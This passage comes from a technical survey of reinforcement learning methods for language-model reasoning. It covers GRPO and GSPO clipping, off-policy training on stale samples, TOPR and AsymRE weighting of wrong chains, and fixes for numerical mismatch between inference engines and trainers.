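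Other researchers think a single ratio per chain is too coarse. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that it obscures which tokens deserve credit and often needs tight limits that slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) similarly criticizes GSPO for treating a whole reasoning trace as one unit. But GRPO also gives every token in a chain the same advantage, and a token's ratio measures how much the model has changed, not how useful the token was. GSPO instead loses the ability to drop one badly drifted token and keep the rest of its chain. For multi-turn tasks, Zheng and colleagues offer a variant that allows a different advantage for each token.

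### Is GRPO an on-policy method?

In the usual account, GRPO is an on-policy method that can tolerate slightly old samples, because the importance ratio corrects the mismatch and clipping keeps the learner close enough to the sampler for the correction to work. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026) give this account in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*. They consider the objective effective with fresh data, but say that as samples get older, the importance weights become noisy and clipping goes from a detail to the main thing keeping training stable.

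*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same basic update without assuming anything about where the chains came from. It studies REINFORCE with the group's average reward as the baseline, which is GRPO without ratios, clipping or division by the standard deviation. The derivation has three steps, in which $\pi_k$ is the learner before the update.

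**Choose a target.** Look for the policy that earns the most reward while staying close to the current learner, with $\tau$ setting the price of moving away:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k).$$

The best policy is proportional to $\pi_k(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. Taking logarithms, and subtracting to remove the unknown constant, gives a condition on any two chains:

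$$r_1 - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_k(y_1 \mid x)} = r_2 - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_k(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

The condition holds for every pair of chains, whoever wrote them.

To turn the condition into a loss, let $a_i$ be the expression above for chain $i$, with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi$. The loss is the sum of $(a_i - a_j)^2$ over all pairs in the group, which is zero when every pair satisfies the condition.

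**Take one gradient step.** At the start of the step $\pi_\theta = \pi_k$, so all the log-ratios are zero and $a_i - a_j$ is just $r_i - r_j$. The gradient of the loss is

$$-2\tau\sum_{i<j}(r_i - r_j)\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)\big) = -2\tau G\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

Gradient descent on this loss is exactly REINFORCE with the group average as the baseline. The next update starts from a new $\pi_k$ and a new target, and none of the updates use the sampler's probabilities.

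The derivation justifies less than it may seem to. It shows that each step reduces a sensible loss on the chains in the batch (if the step is small enough), but not that a series of such steps leads to the best policy. Yao and colleagues give a counterexample themselves. There are three possible answers with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and a fixed sampler picks them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.58. The push on each answer is its frequency times its advantage:

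- 0.3 × (0 − 0.58) = −0.174 for the worst answer
- 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.58) = +0.132 for the middle one
- 0.1 × (1 − 0.58) = +0.042 for the best

For a simple model with one adjustable score per answer, these pushes never change, so the model ends up always giving the middle answer. Fresh samples would prevent this, because the model's average reward would rise above 0.8 as it improved, and the middle answer's advantage would turn negative.

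Training therefore needs a way to control the updates or change which samples count. Yao and colleagues argue that clipping's real role is to control the updates, and that the importance weights are almost irrelevant.

### Testing clipping and weighting separately

To test this, Yao and colleagues removed parts of GRPO one at a time. In their main experiments, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K and varied the age of the samples. In one setting, the samples were between 8 and 23 updates old. In the most extreme setting, all the samples came from the initial model.

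Removing the importance weights while keeping the clipping limits at 0.2 made almost no difference, but training collapsed when the clipping was removed too. When the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained with GSPO, the learning curves with and without GSPO's chain-level weight mostly overlapped.

Both results make sense because, with narrow clipping limits, most of the tokens that still have a gradient have ratios near 1, so deleting the weights can't change much. This is even clearer in the GSPO test, where the limits kept a correct chain's weight from exceeding 1.0008. The experiments are good evidence that the weights are unnecessary with ordinary clipping, but they don't show that a trainer can do without the sampler's probabilities, because the trainer still needs the ratio to determine which tokens to drop.

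Widening the clipping range is a stronger test, because the usual account favors keeping it narrow. Yao and colleagues widened it from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3.0 in the version without importance weights. This sped up learning without reducing stability in every setting except the one that used only the initial model's chains. Raising the learning rate with the original range didn't make learning as fast.

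Another variant dropped every token outside the limits, including tokens that had moved in the wrong direction, like the third one in the table. Training was fast at first but tended to collapse later. Restoring the gradient for tokens that had moved very far the wrong way gave a better balance of speed and stability. PPO's one-sided rule therefore seems to matter because it keeps the gradients that correct mistakes.

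If samples don't have to represent the learner's distribution, a trainer can also reweight them. Yao and colleagues multiplied each chain's update by $e^{A_i}$. In the group of eight, this would make a correct chain count about ten times as much as a wrong one, on top of the difference in advantage. On a larger set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way earned higher rewards than with GRPO and ended up about as far from its starting point as it did with GRPO.

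These findings fit Tian and colleagues' work on very stale samples. Their method, μ-GRPO, divides a training run into a few large stages, for example four, and samples only once per stage. It uses loose clipping limits and, to counter the collapse described earlier, leaves out tokens that follow an abandoned prefix in below-average chains. On five models, it matched or beat standard GRPO in about half the time.

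I think the off-policy account better explains why GRPO tolerates old samples, but the usual account is still right that this tolerance has a limit. Neither account gives a formula for that limit.

### Reusing a batch or keeping an old sampler

The trainer can make several updates before the sampler's weights change, either by reusing the same chains or by using new chains from the sampler for each update. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods with on-policy GRPO.

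They also prove a lower bound on how much one update changes the success rate. For a sampler $\mu$, the current learner $\pi_k$ and any new policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_k) \ge L_\mu(\pi) - 2\,\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\mu) - 2\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi_k,\mu).$$

Here $L_\mu$ is the average advantage of the new policy, estimated from the sampler's chains using whole-chain ratios, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the sampler's rewards. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of chains. The last term is the penalty for using an old sampler, and it is zero in on-policy training. The factor $(1-\sigma)/\sigma$ is 1 for a problem the sampler solves half the time and about 9 for one it solves 1% of the time, and it grows without limit as the success rate approaches 0 or 1. Mroueh and colleagues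 use this growth to justify leaving out groups in which every chain gets the same reward.

The bound is too weak to guarantee improvement. Suppose on-policy training raises a success rate from 25% to 45% while moving as little probability as possible. Then $\sigma = 0.433$, $L_\mu = 0.2/0.433 = 0.46$ and the penalty is 0.52, so the bound guarantees only that the success rate won't fall by more than 6 points. With rewards of 0 and 1, the right-hand side can never be positive. For such rewards the proof also works without the two factors of 2, and the bound then guarantees the full 20-point gain in this example. But it applies to whole-chain ratios, not to the token-level ratios that GRPO uses in practice.

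On GSM8K, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, on-policy GRPO was unstable and peaked at 45%. Refreshing the sampler's weights only once every ten updates raised the peak to 50%, but so did staying on-policy and leaving out groups whose samples all received the same reward, so old samples were not inherently better. With ten updates on each batch, the model learned more slowly over one pass through the data, and that pass took ten times as long. All these runs used a sampling temperature of 0.1, which produces many near-identical chains, so the instability may be less severe at normal temperatures.

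With larger models, the old sampler made little difference to accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 30.2% on AIME 2024 with on-policy training and 30.5% with a sampler that changed every ten updates. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it averaged 85.2% with on-policy training and 84.7% with the old sampler. A 7-billion-parameter model reached the same training reward either way, but training ran 1.35 times as fast with the old sampler because the software copied new weights to the sampler less often.

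### How many updates developers make

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives unusually specific training settings for a large reasoning model. In each round, the model generated 8,192 outputs, 16 for each of 512 problems. The trainer split them at random into 16 batches of 512 and made one update on each. Each output was used only once, but by the last batch, the model had been updated 15 times since generating the data. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained purely by reinforcement learning, went through 10,400 updates, or about 650 rounds of sampling. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

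For the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 itself, the developers set $\epsilon$ to 10. This puts the upper limit on the ratio at 11 and the lower limit at −9. Ratios can't be negative, so clipping never removes the gradient of a token in a wrong chain. The developers explain that a lower value cut off the gradients of many tokens and made the model worse, while a higher one could make training unstable. The paper's formula uses whole-chain ratios, for which a limit of 11 would be fairly strict, because an average rise of 0.024% per token reaches it over 10,000 tokens. But the developers' remark about token gradients suggests that the software clipped token by token, which would make the limit very loose and fit Yao and colleagues' results with wide limits.

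Later work varies in the number of updates per batch. Zheng and colleagues used four for GSPO, the number Tian and colleagues call typical for GRPO, while Yang and colleagues used 16 in *Thinking Seeds*. GSPO is now also used outside Qwen. *Glasseek* (2026) bases its training of search agents on it, and *ACLArena* (2026) uses it for every stage of training an agent on a sequence of tasks, citing the noise that token-level ratios accumulate over long interactions.

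## Wrong answers sampled by an earlier version of the model: TOPR

GRPO usually draws new samples after a few updates. When training continues on much older chains, raising the probability of a correct chain is fairly safe, but lowering the probability of a wrong one can ruin the model. TOPR (Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE) therefore weights correct and wrong chains differently.

### Why the push doesn't fade

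Suppose a model has one adjustable score (a logit) for each possible answer, and a wrong answer gets a reward of −1. Each time a wrong answer $y$ appears in the data, REINFORCE lowers its logit by an amount proportional to $1 - \pi_\theta(y)$. The expected decrease is that amount times the probability that the answer appears.

Suppose the sampler gave a wrong answer 50% of the time, and training has since cut this to 1%. With fresh samples, the expected push away from that answer is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. With the old samples, it is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, which is 50 times larger. Multiplying by the importance ratio, 0.01/0.5 = 1/50, brings it back to 0.0099.

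The gap keeps growing as the wrong answer's probability falls. At one in a million, the push from fresh samples almost disappears because the model almost never gives that answer, while the push from the old samples rises to nearly 0.5 and stays there. Old correct answers don't have this problem, because their push shrinks as their probability approaches 1. If a correct answer has gone from 50% to 99%, the push from the old samples is only 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005.

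The same difference shows up in the objective. With rewards of 1 and −1 and no importance ratio, REINFORCE on old samples maximizes

$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \mu(y) \log \pi_\theta(y) \;-\; \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \mu(y) \log \pi_\theta(y),$$

where $\mu$ is the sampler. The first sum can't exceed zero. The second part has no upper limit, because $-\log \pi_\theta(y)$ grows forever as a wrong answer's probability approaches zero. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, describe this as a destructive force on the model's weights. Making a wrong answer extremely rare is harmless in itself, but the same weights also produce every other answer.

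### TOPR's weights

TOPR gives correct chains full weight and multiplies the update for each wrong chain by its importance ratio, capped at 1:

$$\nabla J_{\text{TOPR}} = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \mu(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) \;-\; \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \mu(y) \min\!\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)},\, 1\Big) \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y).$$

In the example, the wrong answer gets a weight of 0.02, which brings the push back down to 0.0099. Without the cap, a single wrong chain that has become much more likely since sampling could have a ratio large enough to dominate the update.

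These weights give the objective an upper bound. As long as a wrong chain is no more likely than it was under the sampler, it contributes $-\pi_\theta(y)$, which can't exceed zero. Correct chains contribute a multiple of $\log \pi_\theta(y)$ plus a constant, which is also bounded above. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective has no upper bound if wrong chains have a fixed positive minimum weight, however small.

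Weighting correct chains by the ratio too would be stable, but it would make learning slow. An update on one problem can lower the probability of a correct chain for another. If that chain has dropped from 50% to 1%, its ratio is 0.02, so training on it would barely raise its probability again. TOPR gives correct chains full weight, which lets their probability recover. However, TOPR no longer follows the true policy gradient, because it imitates the sampler on correct chains.

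Several methods differ only in these weights:

| Method | Weight on correct chains | Weight on wrong chains |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE without ratios | 1 | 1 |
| Training on correct chains only | 1 | 0 |
| Importance sampling | ratio | ratio |
| Truncated importance sampling (TIS) | ratio, at most 1 | ratio, at most 1 |
| TOPR | 1 | ratio, at most 1 |

TOPR uses the ratio of the whole chain, so small per-token differences compound with length. If the learner finds every token 1% less likely than the sampler did, a wrong chain of 512 tokens gets a weight of about 0.006. For long chains, TOPR may therefore be close to training on correct chains only. Le Roux and colleagues limited chains to 512 tokens, so their experiments don't test this.

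### What happened in training

Le Roux and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each GSM8K training problem from Llama 3 8B and trained on them for one pass without sampling again. REINFORCE without ratios improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its outputs didn't contain a final answer in the required form. PPO made little progress because clipping soon removed most of the data. DPO did better but stayed well below TOPR.

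Training on correct chains only was stable but reached a substantially lower accuracy than TOPR. The wrong chains helped most on problems that the model rarely solved. With TOPR, there were fewer test problems on which none or only a few of the model's attempts were correct. TOPR almost doubled the base model's accuracy on the harder MATH problems.

Ordinary importance sampling, without a cap, performed as well as TOPR in the default setup, but its gradients kept growing. The training software shrank any gradient above a fixed size, which masked this growth. When Le Roux and colleagues relaxed that limit and used data with 60% wrong chains, TOPR still improved on the base model, but importance sampling made the model worse and increased unusable outputs from 12% to 31%.

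### How much weight wrong chains should get

With on-policy samples, a baseline changes only the noise in the gradient. With old samples, it also changes what the model learns. For rewards of 1 and −1 and a baseline $c$, a correct chain has an advantage of $1-c$ and a wrong one $-(1+c)$. If a fraction $p$ of the chains are correct, their share of the total weight is

$$\tilde p = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1+c)}.$$

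The usual baseline, the average reward, always gives correct chains exactly 50% of the weight. Le Roux and colleagues varied the baseline $c$ on two datasets of 50,000 chains, one with 10% correct chains and the other with 50%. On both, TOPR did best when correct chains had about 10–20% of the weight. For the half-correct dataset, a 15% share means a baseline of 0.7, well above the average reward of 0. One likely reason is that wrong chains come mostly from hard problems, so giving them more weight shifts training towards those problems.

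Truncated importance sampling did much worse than TOPR when correct chains made up a very small share of the data, because it couldn't restore their probability once it had fallen. But its best accuracy on GSM8K was slightly higher than TOPR's. Giving correct chains full weight, as TOPR does, seems to make training less sensitive to the mix of data without raising the best accuracy.

Le Roux and colleagues also directly changed the mix of correct and wrong solutions. They sampled 64 solutions per problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the dataset with wrong ones. Over several rounds of sampling and training, the model reached 79.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sampling. The method helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce.

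### Asymmetric REINFORCE

By contrast, *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler method, AsymRE, which uses no importance ratios and so doesn't need the sampler's probabilities. It lowers the baseline slightly, so that correct chains count more and wrong ones less.

They prove where this works for a model with one score per answer, a fixed sampler, and training that continues until the policy settles. Let $V$ be the baseline and $V^\mu$ the sampler's average reward:

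- If $V < V^\mu$, the final policy is at least as good as the sampler and generally keeps several answers in use.
- If $V = V^\mu$, the policy keeps only the answer with the largest product of frequency and advantage (or several, if they tie).
- If $V > V^\mu$, the result depends on the starting policy, and it can be worse than the sampler.

The change at $V^\mu$ is abrupt. With rewards of 0 and 1, training at exactly this average leaves only the most frequent correct answer, no matter how many others there are.

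The theorem also explains the counterexample from Yao and colleagues, in which the model ends up always giving the second-best of three answers when the baseline equals the average reward of 0.58. With a baseline of 0, the theorem's formula gives a final policy that chooses the second-best answer 83% of the time and the best answer 17% of the time. If the model then resamples and repeats the training, the best answer becomes the most common after nine rounds.

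In this example, the baseline has to be below 0.4 for the model to eventually find the best answer. With a baseline of 0.5, just below the average, the best answer still disappears in the first round. Arnal and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists, and add that a very low baseline makes learning much slower.

They tested AsymRE on MATH with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, using rewards of 1 and −1 and refreshing the sampler only once every 250 updates. Accuracy improved as they raised the baseline toward the average reward, but collapsed once the baseline reached or passed it. All seven Llama runs with the baseline set to the average collapsed, while lowering the baseline by 0.1 kept training stable.

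*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) and Yao and colleagues show that lowering the baseline is the same as adding a small imitation term for every sampled output. So if all eight chains for a problem are wrong, the ordinary baseline gives them zero advantage, but the lowered one gives each +0.1, and the model becomes slightly more likely to repeat them.

Le Roux and colleagues are more sceptical about baselines. They argue that a baseline guarantees stability only if it is low enough that no chain has a negative advantage, and then the model learns nothing from its mistakes. This is compatible with Arnal and colleagues' theorem because the two results concern different quantities. Arnal and colleagues' proof shows that when the baseline is below the average reward, the policy's probabilities converge but its logits can grow without limit. Growing logits do no harm in a table with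 a separate logit for each answer, but they might in a neural network, so the experiments are stronger evidence of stability in language models than the theorem is.

The two papers also seem to disagree about baselines, since TOPR did best with one above the average and AsymRE needs one below it. The importance ratio probably explains the difference. In TOPR, the ratio shrinks the push against a wrong chain as the chain becomes unlikely, so the trainer can give wrong chains a lot of weight at the start. In AsymRE the push never fades, so it has to be weaker from the beginning.

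### Learning from wrong answers alone

Wrong chains are worth some effort to keep. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only its correct chains or only its wrong ones, resampling throughout training. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts solves a problem:

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
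|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct chains only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong chains only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct chains at 0.1 weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model that never trained on a correct answer scored within a point of GRPO on single attempts and outscored it with 256 attempts. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a 3.3-point gap there is one problem. Training on correct chains alone made the model's answers less varied, which lowered its score when it had many attempts.

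Zhu and colleagues explain the result at the level of single tokens. Lowering the probability of a wrong token raises the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities, so most of the probability moves to tokens that were already likely. The downward push on the wrong token is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is its current probability, so it fades as the token becomes rare. Training on old samples without importance ratios removes the factor of $\pi$, and the push no longer fades in this way. The result is therefore good evidence that fresh wrong chains are valuable, but it doesn't show that stale ones are safe.

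Even with fresh samples, performance declined after hundreds of updates on wrong chains alone. Including correct chains at a tenth of the weight of wrong ones prevented this. If a model solves 63% of its attempts, that setting gives correct chains about 15% of the total weight, which is within the range that worked best for TOPR. The agreement may be a coincidence. Most of Zhu and colleagues' evidence also comes from Qwen models, which are unusually good at mathematics before this training.

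The kind of mistake also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding that a model learns substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. A wrong solution that the model being trained would no longer write is probably much less useful in this way.

### Newer and larger tests

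Training on moderately old samples may not require a special off-policy method. *Part II* (2025), a report on the training system ROLL Flash, compared several off-policy methods on Qwen3-8B-Base with samples up to two or eight versions old. It also introduced a version of TOPR with adjustable weights for correct and wrong chains. All the methods reached similar accuracy, and ordinary GRPO did well. This is consistent with the collapses above, since Arnal and colleagues used samples up to 250 updates old.

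AsymRE had mixed results in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026). When trained on old samples, it averaged 48.4% over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. It did better than GRPO on MATH-500 (79.2% to 70.2%) but more than four points worse on two of the three competition exams. The comparison used only one setting for AsymRE, so it may understate what the method can do.

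Small differences in such comparisons call for some caution. *Probe the Harness* (2026) found that details of the test setup, such as which policy the ratio used and which data went into each update, changed the result of a comparison on stale data or how that result should be interpreted.

The largest-scale use of the asymmetry is in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which describes a model whose developers spent more than 10% as much computation on training after pretraining as on pretraining itself. They use GRPO with an extra rule that drops a chain if its advantage is negative and

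$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} > \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a fixed threshold. Correct chains stay in however far the model has moved. The developers reason that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while very off-policy mistakes can mislead it. They report that the rule stabilized some training runs that would otherwise have been unstable, but they give no figures.

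The rule is cruder than TOPR because it keeps or drops a whole chain instead of gradually reducing its weight. But it averages over tokens, so it treats long and short chains alike. If every token has become 1% less likely, the average is about 0.01 for a chain of any length, whereas TOPR would reduce the weight of a 1,000-token chain to almost zero. This is a considerable advantage for reasoning models that write thousands of tokens.

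## Same weights, different probabilities in sampler and trainer

Clipping and TOPR's weights deal with changes in the model since it generated its samples. But training can be off-policy even with fresh chains and a single update per batch, because most systems generate chains with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two programs compute slightly different probabilities for each token. Researchers call this the training-inference mismatch.

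An inference engine optimized for fast generation, such as vLLM or SGLang, samples the outputs. Separate training software, such as FSDP or Megatron, computes the gradients and spreads the work over many GPUs. Using the training software for both jobs would remove most of the mismatch in probabilities, but it would make sampling even slower.

### Where the difference comes from

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change a sum. Most language models use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If a program adds 0.003 to 1 twice and rounds after each addition, the result is 1 both times. If it adds the two small numbers together first and then adds 1, it gets 1.006, which rounds to about 1.0078. Real software does many of its sums at higher precision, but it still rounds between operations, and a large model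 performs billions of operations per token.

The order of additions depends on the kernels (the programs that carry out each operation on a GPU), the number of GPUs sharing the calculation and the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that kernels split long sums into blocks differently depending on how many requests the engine is processing. The same engine can therefore compute different token probabilities for the same prompt at busy and quiet times.

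Rounding can have a much larger effect in a mixture-of-experts model. The model sends each token through the highest-scoring experts, so if two have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can make the sampler and trainer use different experts for the same token.

The log-probabilities that the sampler and trainer assign to a token can differ most when the token is unlikely. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) proves an upper bound on this difference that is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The bound is 99 times larger for a token at 1% than for one at 99%. The paper therefore proposes leaving very unlikely tokens out of the training objective.

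### The first reports

Yao, Liu and colleagues described the problem in *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training* (August 2025). They compared vLLM and FSDP on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and found that, for some tokens, one program gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0.

They suspected vLLM, so they changed it to return the exact probabilities it sampled from and to compute its last layer in 32-bit precision. This helped, but a gap remained. In a later talk, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (2026), they reported that the largest gap was only about 0.4 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The largest gap in a response grew with the response's length and with how differently the two programs divided the model among GPUs.

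In *When Speed Kills Stability* (September 2025), Jiacai Liu, Li and colleagues linked the mismatch to training collapse. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO to reason with tools, sampling 1,024 chains per step. Four runs, some with one update per batch and others with four, learned steadily for a while and then collapsed as their gradients suddenly grew. The usual fixes didn't help, and ordinary staleness couldn't be the cause because the one-update runs collapsed too.

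That is an argument by elimination, and a growing gap could be a symptom of a failing run instead of its cause. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests this directly. It introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match FSDP's bit for bit, and compares it with vLLM in otherwise identical runs. The runs used REINFORCE with one update per batch.

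On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run improved for 280 steps, then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. Training a dense 1.7-billion-parameter model was also much more stable with VeXact. Since only the engine differed, this is strong evidence that numerical differences alone can make a run collapse.

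### How a small gap becomes a large one

The average gap per token in these experiments was small. One explanation for the damage is that an update can raise a good token's probability in the trainer without raising it in the inference engine. In the VeXact experiments, over the first ten steps of training on GSM8K, 17.3% of tokens' probabilities moved in the opposite direction to their advantage with vLLM, and none did with VeXact. The zero is surprising because updates on other chains usually push some tokens the wrong way, so this measurement deserves some caution.

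The gap can also compound during training. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), a report by the Ling Team at Inclusion AI on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, proves that under certain conditions each update multiplies the KL divergence between the two programs by a factor above 1. *Beyond Precision* (2026) likewise finds that the gap depends on the weights training has reached, and that smaller updates suppress it. It proposes scheduling the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

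### Truncated importance sampling

Because of the mismatch, the samples come from a different distribution than the trainer's, and the standard correction is an importance ratio. GRPO already has such a ratio, but it often doesn't correct the mismatch, because many training programs recompute the old probabilities with the trainer after sampling. The ratio is then between the trainer's current and earlier probabilities, so it is exactly 1 on the first update, whatever probabilities the inference engine used.

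Feng Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling (TIS), which weights each token by its importance ratio, capped at a fixed maximum $C$:

$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\ C\right).$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability the inference engine recorded and $\pi$ is the trainer's probability for the same token. When there are several updates per batch, $\pi$ uses the weights from the time of sampling, and GRPO's clipped ratio accounts for weight changes since then. Suppose the engine gave a token 10%, the trainer gives it 30% with the same weights, and an update raises that to 33%. TIS reduces $\pi/\mu$ from 3 to the cap, say 2, while GRPO's ratio is 1.1.

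With the cap, the gradient is no longer correct on average, even for a single token given its prefix, but Yao and colleagues found that uncapped ratios could make training crash. Their 32-billion-parameter model trained better with TIS, while on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the gap was smaller, TIS didn't always help but did no harm. (*Probe the Harness* also tested TIS on stale samples, with a cap of 2.)

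A correction lets developers deliberately widen the gap between sampler and trainer. Liyuan Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) built FlashRL, which generates chains with 8-bit numbers to save time. Without a correction, the lower precision made the trained model worse. With TIS, the model matched one trained on 16-bit samples with TIS and did better than one trained the ordinary way without TIS. *AIS* (2026) argues that no single strength of correction suits every batch, and adjusts the strength according to how noisy the correction weights are.

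### Dropping tokens or whole chains

Capping assumes that a token with a very large ratio still carries useful information. IcePop, the method behind Ring-1T, treats such a token as noise. It uses the importance ratio as the weight if it lies between two limits, and otherwise drops the token from the update. The Ling Team set the limits at 0.5 and 5. These are the weights for four hypothetical tokens:

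| Trainer's probability | Engine's probability | Ratio | TIS with a cap of 2 | IcePop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 50% | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 30% | 10% | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 20% | 1% | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

TIS and IcePop differ most on the token in the third row, where the sampler's and trainer's probabilities are furthest apart. TIS gives this token more weight than a normal one, while IcePop gives it none.

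The Ling Team compared the methods on Ring-mini-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 16.8 billion parameters. The model scored 63% on AIME 2025 before training. IcePop improved this by over 14% and finished about 6% ahead of TIS in relative terms. On Ring-1T, the gradients and the gap between sampler and trainer both grew rapidly under plain GRPO, while IcePop kept them under control. The Ling Team acknowledges that the remaining numerical differences could still cause instability.

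Both methods work token by token, so they leave out the prefix. Jiacai Liu and colleagues instead use the ratio of the whole chain and drop any chain whose ratio exceeds a limit. Li and Liu (2025) describe the choice as a trade-off between bias, which pushes training towards the wrong solution, and variance, which stalls it. Token-level weights have more bias, and chain-level weights have more variance.

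DeepSeek-V3.2's rule for dropping very off-policy wrong chains also addresses the mismatch. The rule takes the sampler's probabilities directly from the inference engine, so it measures staleness and numerical differences together. Jiacai Liu and colleagues say the rule adopts their own masking, in a version that uses the geometric mean of the token ratios.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* also describes two ways to make the trainer's calculation more like the sampler's:

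- **Keep Routing** records which experts each token used during sampling and makes the trainer use the same ones. DeepSeek found this crucial for stability and has used it since its V3-0324 model.
- **Keep Sampling Mask** applies when the sampler excludes unlikely tokens. If the sampler keeps only the tokens that make up the top 90% of the probability, a token at 45% rises to 50%. The trainer excludes the same tokens, so that its probabilities rise too.

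Neither removes rounding differences, but they prevent two of the larger discrepancies without discarding any data.

### Switching to a more precise number format

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, trace the mismatch to bfloat16. An older 16-bit format, FP16, spends more of its bits on precision and fewer on range:

| Format | Next number above 1 | Largest number |
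|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 1.0078 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 1.00098 | about 66,000 |

Developers prefer bfloat16 for pretraining because pretraining produces very large and very small values. Qi and colleagues argue that a pretrained model's values already fall within a narrower range, so reinforcement learning can use a format with less range and more precision.

FP16's rounding steps are eight times finer than BF16's, which matters most for whole chains. Suppose the two programs' log-probabilities differ by a random error of about 0.01 per token. Over 10,000 tokens, independent errors add up to about 1, so the chain's ratio is typically wrong by a factor of 2.7. If the errors are eight times smaller, that factor is 1.13. Qi and colleagues measured a chain-level mismatch about 24 times smaller with FP16.

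They tested the effect on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound method should reach nearly 100% on these training problems. Some methods were run in two training frameworks, VeRL and Oat:

| Method | Format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | bfloat16 | 73% (VeRL), 84% (Oat) | collapsed |
| GRPO with TIS | bfloat16 | 82% (VeRL), 88% (Oat) | collapsed |
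| GRPO with whole-chain masking | bfloat16 | 95% | stable but slow |
| Policy gradient with the chain's ratio | FP16 | 99% | stable |

On AIME 2024, the FP16 run reached 39% and whole-chain masking reached 34%. With FP16, the choice of algorithm made almost no difference, and even the uncapped chain-level ratio became usable. FP16 also helped on a 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

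Qi and colleagues point out that reducing the mismatch has another advantage over correcting for it in the loss. A correction makes the gradient right for the trainer's probabilities, but users get text from the inference engine, and the weights may not be quite optimal for that engine. Reducing the mismatch improves both the gradient and how well the weights suit the inference engine. It also avoids the extra pass that TIS and masking need to compute the old probabilities in the trainer. That pass takes about a quarter of the trainer's computation.

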